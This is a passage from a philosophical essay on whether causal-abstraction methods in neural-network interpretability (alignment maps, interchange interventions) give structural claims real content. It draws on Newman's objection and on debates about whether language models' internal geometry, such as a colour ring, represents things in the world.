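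An ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this difference. The items in the equality task were random numbers, so almost every item in the test set was new, and the untrained network still scored over 80%. The map had probably learned to compare the items itself. A map that can do the task will succeed on new examples of it, whatever the network does. A test with new names is harder because having learned to recognise particular names doesn't help, but a more powerful map might pass it too.

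### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps and are willing to permit every map. On this view, any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it that fits inside the network.

They defend this view with an interventionist account of causal explanation, on which we explain something by saying what would have happened if things had been different. A match under any alignment map meets this standard, because we can use it to work out how to change the network so that its output changes as the algorithm predicts, and to change one variable while leaving the others alone. They find it hard to see what more we could demand of an explanation that only has to cover one fixed set of inputs and outputs, in one network at one time.

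We nearly always want more than that. We observe only a small sample of what a network does, we want to know how it will respond to further training, and we usually have only a rough idea of what the task includes. Geiger and colleagues therefore expect a good explanation to predict behaviour in new circumstances. Suppose a child passes the equality test with shapes and faces, and we say she does it by working out *B*₁ and *B*₂ and comparing them. If she can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, we should expect her to pass when arrows replace the faces, and if she fails, we were wrong about what she had learned.

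They also cite evidence from language models. A 2025 paper by Huang and others found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would behave on variants of a task. For example, someone might find the variables a model uses to decide whether a price in dollars lies between two numbers, then use them to predict how well it will do with prices in Turkish lira.

This answer separates the trained Pythia model from the untrained one, because only the trained model's match carried over to new names. It helps less in choosing between two algorithms for the same task. And-Or and And-Or-And give the same answer for all inputs, so they make identical predictions about a network that performs the task correctly. To distinguish them, we would have to look at the network's mistakes, the effects of further training, or interventions under a map fixed beforehand.

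A more accurate match isn't always a better explanation either. Suppose a network follows the equality algorithm except that it treats one pair of different items as the same. Another algorithm, with this mistake built into *B*₂, matches the network perfectly. Geiger and colleagues think we might still prefer the original algorithm, because it is simpler and may predict more. It also lets us say that the network has made a mistake about those two items, whereas on the other algorithm it has done what it should. But preferring the original algorithm means ranking explanations by something other than IIA.

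### Many matches for one network

Work before the theorem also suggested that causal matches are too easy to find. According to Sutter and colleagues, Méloux and others showed earlier in 2025 that several algorithms can match the same network, and that one algorithm can match different parts of a network's activation space.

Some of this freedom is harmless. If a map assigns five coordinates to *B*₁, we can rotate those five among themselves and get another map with the same IIA, because every swap copies all five together. We can also relabel the values. An algorithm that records whether each pair is different, and then checks whether the two records agree, gives the same output as the original after every swap. Interchange interventions only copy values, so they can't show whether a value stands for "same" or "different". *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*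 (2026) also states that the alignment maps between a given network and a given algorithm are not unique.

Other differences matter more because they concern where a variable is represented. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree exactly under corresponding interventions without this establishing where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To establish that, we must also assign each of the algorithm's variables its own block of the network's variables. An alignment map lets us redraw these blocks, which is why *B*₂ could appear in a circuit that never calculated it separately.

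Restricting the maps to linear ones removes the theorem's guarantee, because the proof needs maps that can send each mixture wherever we like. But misleading matches are still possible. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear alignment maps produce "parasite" features, which link causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the variable the researcher is looking for. In one of its tasks, a more expressive linear map could make the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps limited to rotations were less prone to this but missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility.

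This can happen even with a rotation, as a made-up layer of three units shows. The first unit, *u*₁, is 1 if the subject is feminine and −1 if it is masculine, and has no effect on later layers. The second, *u*₂, is 0 for every ordinary sentence. The third, *u*₃, is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The network produces a plural verb if *u*₃ + 2*u*₂ is positive, so for ordinary sentences the verb's number depends only on *u*₃.

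Rotating the first two coordinates by 45 degrees gives *v* = (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/√2 and *w* = (*u*₂ − *u*₁)/√2. For a sentence with a masculine singular subject, *v* is −0.71 and *w* is 0.71. If we replace *v* with its value from a sentence with a feminine singular subject, 0.71, and rotate back, *u*₁ becomes 0 and *u*₂ becomes 1. The total is now −1 + 2 = 1, so the verb becomes plural, although both subjects were singular and the swap carried only information about gender. This happens because *v* mixes *u*₁, which varies with gender but doesn't affect the verb, with *u*₂, so the swap changes *u*₂, which normally stays constant but does affect the verb.

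Makelov and others described illusions of this kind in 2024. In reply, Wu and others argued that they may be artefacts of particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether they count as illusions depends on what we mean by causation. In the made-up layer, the swap does cause the verb to change, but it would be a mistake to conclude that gender affects the verb when nobody intervenes. We could detect such cases by checking whether the swap produces activations that never occur in ordinary use, as it does here when *u*₂ becomes 1. But this check can also flag legitimate swaps, because even they can produce a combination of values that no ordinary input does.

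### Is this Newman's objection again?

The claim that some internal relations fit an algorithm's steps has little content, as we have already seen. If Sutter and colleagues' assumptions hold, the claim that some alignment map makes the network match the algorithm under interventions has hardly more, because this is true of every algorithm for the task.

The two proofs work in much the same way. Newman copies a relation onto a set through an arbitrary matching of objects, and Sutter and colleagues copy the algorithm's causal structure onto the network through an arbitrary matching of activation vectors. In both cases the structure fits because we define it to fit, and the only obstacle is having too few objects or activation vectors.

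Perhaps surprisingly, the relations in the theorem are causal. If we carry out one of its swaps, the output will change as the algorithm requires. So requiring causal relations doesn't help if we may define the variables they connect however we like. Melia and Saatsi's proposal to add "by physical law" to structural claims fails for a similar reason if the properties can be anything.

There are two important differences from Newman's case. First, his result follows from set theory and the number of objects alone, whereas Theorem 1 depends on facts about the network. For instance, if a layer merges two inputs that the algorithm must tell apart, assumption 2 is false and the proof no longer applies. Second, the theorem concerns only the claim that some map exists. A claim about one particular map can easily be false, even if that map is complicated. When Sutter and colleagues report 100% IIA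 for a map on an untrained model, they show that this map lets us steer the model's output in a certain way, but not that the model follows the algorithm when nobody is steering it.

Causal tests can therefore give a structural claim content, but only if the researcher accepts two commitments. The first is that a network's behavior after an intervention on its activations is a guide to how it normally works, even when the intervention produces activations that would never occur naturally.

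The researcher must also restrict the interventions. An alignment map determines which changes to the activations count as changing *B*₂ and leaving *B*₁ alone, so choosing which maps to permit also means choosing which interventions to permit. Successful swaps cannot justify the choice, because swaps succeed for every algorithm when the maps are unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues recognise that an interventionist account of explanation does not by itself give a reason to exclude any map. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps for researchers who have reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, but admit that they can't formally justify their own inclination to believe this. Suppose the researcher finds that swapping a "hue" coordinate from orange into red changes the output as the colour ring predicts. She still has to say which kinds of map she allowed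 when she looked for that coordinate, and why a swap through another kind, which might favour one of the 59 other rings, would not have counted.

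## Does tying the structure to inputs and to the world give the claim content?

The researcher knows which word produced each of her six activation vectors, and she can see how the network responds to each word. She can use this knowledge to anchor a structure, that is, to fix in advance what some of its elements correspond to. One place on the ring corresponds to the word "red" if she anchors the ring to the network's inputs, and to the colour red if she anchors it to the world. A network that has received only text might satisfy the claim about inputs without satisfying the claim about the world.

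### Anchoring to inputs and outputs

Tying a ring structure to inputs adds almost nothing to the claim if the relation is left unspecified. Suppose a researcher claims that some relation links the vector for "red" to the vector for "orange", the vector for "orange" to the vector for "yellow", and so on around a circle of six color words. The list of those six pairs is itself such a relation, so the claim is true if the six words produce six different vectors, which they normally do even in an untrained network.

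The labels are much more useful once she names a relation. Suppose she counts two vectors as neighbours if their cosine similarity is above a set threshold. Without labels, any of the 60 possible rings would make her claim true, but with them only the ring that puts the colours in hue order would.

She wouldn't need all six labels. If she knew that the ring followed the hue order but could identify only red, two possibilities would remain, because either of red's neighbours could be orange. Identifying orange as well would settle the rest, but identifying green instead would not, because green is opposite red and a reflection of the ring can leave both in place. Anchoring therefore solves the problem of symmetry, where we have found a ring but can't tell its places apart. It doesn't solve Newman's objection, which is about which relation forms the ring, because labels don't determine that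 relation.

Tying the structure to outputs as well makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose the network answers "warm" to red, orange and yellow and "cool" to green, blue and purple. The researcher thinks the network finds each word's place on the ring and then checks which half of the ring it is in. A colleague thinks the network looks each word up in a list. If the researcher means only that some internal states play the part of places on the ring, she can call red's vector "place 1", orange's "place 2" and so on. Place 1 then leads to the answer "warm", as it should, because red's vector does. But this would be equally true if the network used a list, as her colleague thinks.

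An extreme case is Ned Block's "Blockhead", an imaginary machine that holds an apparently meaningful conversation by following a look-up table. Lyre (2024) uses it in *Understanding AI* to show the limits of judging a system by its behaviour.

### How far the comparison with Ketland goes

Sutter and colleagues' theorem about alignment maps resembles Ketland's result that a theory's Ramsey sentence fixes the observable part of the world but leaves the rest free apart from its size. Their theorem fixes the inputs and outputs and leaves the interior free, apart from conditions on capacity. Like the condition on size in Ketland's theorem, these conditions guarantee that there is enough material to copy the structure onto.

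Ketland's theorem doesn't cover theories that name a relation between the observable part and the rest, such as Russell's co-punctuality, but this does little to weaken the comparison. For a network, the corresponding relation holds between an input and the activation vector it produces, and the researcher has a record of it. Naming this relation adds little to her claim, because if every input has its own vector, any way of sorting the inputs also sorts the vectors. In the equality task, for instance, we can always pick out the vectors from inputs whose last two items match, whether or not later layers treat those vectors alike. Sutter and colleagues' theorem holds even though the network's weights already determine which vector each input produces.

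The comparison with Russell fails in one respect, because our researcher has access to the network's interior. Geiger and colleagues imagine scientists who can record and alter any part of a brain as precisely as they like, and point out that researchers can often do this with artificial networks, limited only by computing power. So our researcher can test an anchored claim that names cosine similarity, whereas Russell could not test claims about unperceived events. She can no longer run that test if she replaces cosine similarity with "some relation".

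But she can have complete access and still not know which relation to name. Geiger and colleagues cite a long line of writers who argued that even unlimited data about the brain would leave us far from explaining thought. They also warn that loose rules for matching algorithms to a system may allow too many claims about what its states represent, because what a state represents depends partly on the algorithm it belongs to.

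### The octopus

Suppose the researcher does find that cosine similarity arranges the vectors in hue order. She may want to conclude that the network represents the colours themselves, not just the words for them.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published a well-known argument against conclusions of this kind in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the things the messages are about, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and begins answering one of the castaways itself. Its replies may seem sensible, but Bender and Koller think it doesn't know what they mean, because it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. They think a language model that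 learns only from text is in the same position.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail eventually, for example if the castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) reply that language models often answer such questions plausibly. They therefore consider an octopus whose replies are always good enough. This makes the argument harder to dismiss, because better performance would no longer count against it. As Williams notes, Bender and Koller were asking whether language models understand language, but we can similarly ask whether a model's internal states represent anything beyond text.

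Anders Søgaard answers the octopus argument by appealing to structure. The way people use words reflects the world to some extent, so a system that learns that pattern of use may acquire internal states with the same structure as the things the words stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite as evidence a 2023 study by Søgaard and others, which found that linear maps could match the representation spaces of 12 language models trained only on text with those of 14 models trained only on images.

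Structure alone doesn't determine what the vectors represent. The researcher has named a relation inside the network, but the match also needs a relation in the world, and Newman's construction can supply one. Any six things form a ring under some relation, so her six vectors match six colours, six people at a table and six stones on a beach. If she specifies similarity of hue, finding that it matches the relation in the network is a real discovery, but the vectors also match the six people under "sits beside". Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Newman and conclude that a mapping between internal states and the world isn't enough to make those states refer to it.

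They allow a possible exception for logical words such as "and". The meaning of such a word consists entirely in its relations to other expressions, so a model that learned those relations might have learned all there is to know about its meaning. The exception doesn't cover a word like "red", which, unlike "and", refers to something in the world.

### Correspondences that a system uses

Many philosophers of cognitive science think that structural matches help to explain how brains represent things, but hardly any think that a match is sufficient for representation. On the usual definition, which Artiga gives in *Understanding Structural Representations*, such a match, or structural correspondence, pairs a relation among internal states with a relation among things in the world. It is an isomorphism except that several states may correspond to one thing.

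Williams explains that if such a match were enough for representation, almost everything would represent almost everything else. The structural accounts therefore add that the system must use the match, and that this use must explain why the system succeeds at some task. They differ on what counts as use. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie appeal to how the system interprets its internal states. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski require the match to be causally relevant to success. Nicholas Shea requires later processing to be sensitive to the relation between the internal states, and calls a match "exploited" if it meets his conditions.

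The standard example comes from the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation. Each of its place cells is most active when the rat is in a particular place. Cells for adjacent places tend to be strongly connected and to fire together, so the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to several models, the rat plans a route by activating this network while staying still, and the connections between the cells determine the shortest way to the goal.

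Suppose a rat can reach food by a short corridor or a long one. If someone blocks the short corridor and the connections between the rat's place cells don't change, the rat will plan a route that no longer exists. If the corridor stays open but the connections for it weaken, the rat will take the long one. In both cases, a worse match between cells and places makes the rat perform worse. The same cells stand in countless other relations, including all those that Newman's construction supplies, but changing those relations would make no difference to the rat. Shea gives the example of neurons that differ slightly in colour. Their colours might happen to match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to them.

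Artiga describes a test for whether a system uses a match, which he credits to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and to Shea. If strengthening the match between the two relations makes success more likely, and weakening it makes success less likely, we have evidence that the system uses it. Even an orderly match can fail this test. In the primary visual cortex, neighboring cells respond to neighboring parts of the visual field. One explanation is that these cells need strong connections, and short connections use less energy. If that is the only reason for the arrangement, we could move some of the cells without changing what they respond to or affect, and the animal would see just as well.

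Some light-sensitive cells fire faster in brighter light, but the relations between their firing rates may also be unnecessary to explain how they work. We can instead list, for each rate, the light intensity that causes it and the effect it has. Artiga argues that we could change the relations freely as long as each rate still corresponded to one intensity of light.

The later layers of the network that sorts colours into warm and cool might treat the six vectors as six separate signals. We could then exchange orange's vector with blue's, adjust how the later layers handle those two, and lose only the hue order. But suppose the network also relies on the ring to classify less common words, such as "amber", whose vector lies between those of orange and yellow. The exchange would then disrupt that classification, because amber's vector would lie between those of blue and yellow. So we may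 need to test the network on more than the six words to tell whether it uses the ring.

Artiga doubts that the structural accounts identify a special kind of representation. Bees that learn to associate yellow with nectar seem to pass the test, because the association helps them only if it corresponds to a reliable link between yellow flowers and food. If a child paints the flowers pink, the bees will learn an association that stops working when the paint is gone. If we tighten the definition to exclude such simple cases, he argues, the extra conditions may provide the explanation instead of the structural match. This is a problem for philosophers who think structure makes something a representation. It matters less to a researcher who only wants to know whether her network uses the ring, though even if it does, the ring may not be the whole explanation.

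### Williams on language models

Williams applies this approach to language models whose only contact with the world is through text. When a model's internal geometry matches a structure in the world, he considers two alternatives to the claim that the model represents that structure. The match may be a coincidence, or the model may be using a match with another structure that happens to resemble the one in the world. For colours, that other structure could be the pattern in which people use colour words. If "red" and "orange" occur in similar contexts, a model that tracks those contexts will place them close together, and its ring will match the hue circle even though the hue circle itself doesn't explain anything the model does.

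The second explanation is a serious possibility. Karkada and colleagues showed that circles of months can arise from word statistics alone. In Abdou and colleagues' study, simple word vectors matched perceived colour about as well as BERT did, so the match was no stronger than we might expect from word statistics. A better match would not rule out this explanation, because the statistics might also match the world better.

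To exclude both rivals, Williams asks two questions, drawing on Shea. The first is whether later processing is causally sensitive to the internal relation. He discusses work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick on how language models answer questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" At certain layers, the models added a vector that changed the answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though in 37% of cases it had no effect. Williams speculates that a model might calculate the difference between its vectors for "France" and "Paris" and apply it to "Poland". If so, its processing would be sensitive to a relation between vectors.

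This evidence doesn't extend to the colour ring. Sensitivity to one difference between vectors doesn't imply sensitivity to distances in general, and Williams says researchers must settle this case by case. In addition, a rat's place cells all exist at the same time and can excite one another, whereas the six colour vectors come from separate runs.

The second question is whether the model's success depends on how well the internal relation matches the one in the world. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its patterns, the match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies. So we can't decide what an internal structure represents until we know what the system is supposed to do.

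### What counts as success

It isn't obvious what a language model is supposed to do. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write that the capital is Warsaw. The answer "Warsaw" is now wrong if the model's task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the next word.

Williams settles this by looking at the model's history. A frog will snap at any small, dark, flying thing, but it has this disposition because such things were usually flies, which are food, so success means catching food. The first stage of training adjusts a language model's weights to make the next word of a text more probable, whether or not the text is true, so the model's task is prediction. Many models then undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer,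 and further training rewards the model for answers this network rates highly. Williams argues that if people prefer accurate answers because they are accurate, accuracy helps explain why the model answers as it does and becomes part of its task.

This argument depends on what the people giving feedback know. If they all believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, they will reward the answer "Sydney". A defender of the argument can reply that the frog's disposition also developed through cases in which the dark thing was not a fly, and that what matters is which property explains the overall pattern of reward. That reply is plausible for capitals, which people can look up, but weaker for subjects on which most people are mistaken.

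Even a model whose only task is prediction could represent the world as a step towards that goal. To continue a text by someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce errors. Williams therefore proposes adjusting a layer's geometry to match the world more closely, then adjusting it to match the word statistics more closely, and seeing which change improves the model's performance more. This test works only if the two structures differ somewhere. Williams suggests cases like "Australia" and "Sydney", which may occur together more often than "Australia" and "Canberra".

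The researcher could do the same with colours. Suppose "red" occurs near "green" more often than near "orange". She could move red's vector towards green's or towards orange's and measure the effect of each change. But she would have to specify which statistics she meant. If they include everything about which words follow which, no structure found in the world can predict text better, because predicting text means matching those statistics. The comparison is informative only if the statistics are simpler, such as how often two colour words occur near each other.

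Chen and colleagues carried out part of such an experiment in 2023. They used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the position the probes associated with its true coordinates. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. Williams argues that because these models had learned only to predict text, Chen and colleagues should have measured success by how probable the answers were, not by whether they were true. Williams also objects that they didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations match word statistics. The experiment supports the claim that the models use these directions, but it leaves open whether the directions represent places or patterns in text about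 places.

### Information and history

Coelho Mollo and Millière give structure a smaller role. They ask what connects an internal state to the thing it refers to, a connection they call referential grounding. They distinguish it from links to sensory states, other words, conversation partners or stores of knowledge, because those links only connect one representation to another. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with this conclusion but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

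The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world through a causal connection, as smoke carries information about fire. A history of selection must also have given the state the function of carrying that information. The second condition makes error possible, because a state that training selected for tracking a fact misrepresents the world when it fails to track that fact. Smoke from a stage machine doesn't misrepresent anything, since smoke does not have the function of indicating fire.

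They think language models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Language models learn from text by people whose words were shaped by contact with the world, so the models are a further link in the same chain. Williams sees a significant difficulty here, because people constantly talk about things that are absent, past, false or fictional, and the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The uranium example suggests that reference is possible despite this, but people who have never seen uranium have seen many other things, and a text-only model has not. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) defends the more limited thesis that language models may have a derivative kind of reference that depends on language.

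Like Williams, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning to meet the second condition. In a summary of the published paper, they suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model that learns only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, and these states affect its predictions. Board games are an unusually favourable case because the rules and earlier moves determine exactly which moves are legal, while nothing comparable determines which colour word comes next in a novel.

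They also deny that cameras or a robot body would be necessary or sufficient. If a device recorded everything millions of people see, hear and do, a network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have far richer data than a language model, but it would still be predicting recordings. In their view, the important thing is what training selected the network's states for. They find newer robot models more interesting because training can preserve internal states that help a robot change its surroundings in the right way.

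On this account, the six colour vectors could refer to colours even if they formed no ring, provided each had the right causal connections and history. The relations between the vectors might contribute but wouldn't be essential.

### Three criteria for representation

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for when activations represent a property, which researchers could apply directly to language models. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. For the word "red", a researcher might check whether a probe can read the hue from the activation vector, whether removing that information makes the model worse at questions about colour, and whether changing the vector to indicate orange makes the model answer as if red things were orange.

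These criteria are demanding, but they concern information rather than structure, so six unrelated vectors could satisfy them. To apply them to the ring, the researcher would have to show that the model uses the relations between the vectors and that it makes the expected mistakes when those relations are wrong. She would also have to say what the task is. Williams wants to derive the task from the model's history, and he says that Harding is content to stipulate it. Stipulating the task makes the experiments easier to run, but it also makes what the vectors represent depend partly on the researcher's choice. She may conclude that the model represents colours if she scores it by the truth of its answers, but that it represents how people use colour words if she scores it by how well it predicts text.

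### What the geometry leaves open

A structural account that ties structure to the world therefore depends on facts outside the network. Suppose two models have exactly the same weights, but one was trained only to predict text and the other reached those weights through fine-tuning that rewarded true answers. This is extremely unlikely but possible. If Poland moved its capital, both models would still answer "Warsaw" the next day when asked to name it. On Williams's account, the first model would have succeeded and the second would have made a mistake, even though the two models have the same activation vectors and the same distances between those vectors.

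Some people will find it hard to accept that a network's past could matter when it makes no difference to what the network does now. They could define success by the network's present role, such as what its users rely on it for, but then content depends on the network's surroundings and may change when someone puts the same network to a different use. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related question about systems that combine a language model with external memory and tools, where it is unclear whether the model, the whole system or some part of it represents the world. They also point out that a model's states might represent features of the world for which people have no concepts, so even a close match with the hue circle wouldn't guarantee that the ring represents hue. Anyone with all the researcher's activation vectors could check that they form a ring in hue order under cosine similarity,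 but to find out whether the ring represents colours, they would also have to ask how the network was trained and what it is for.
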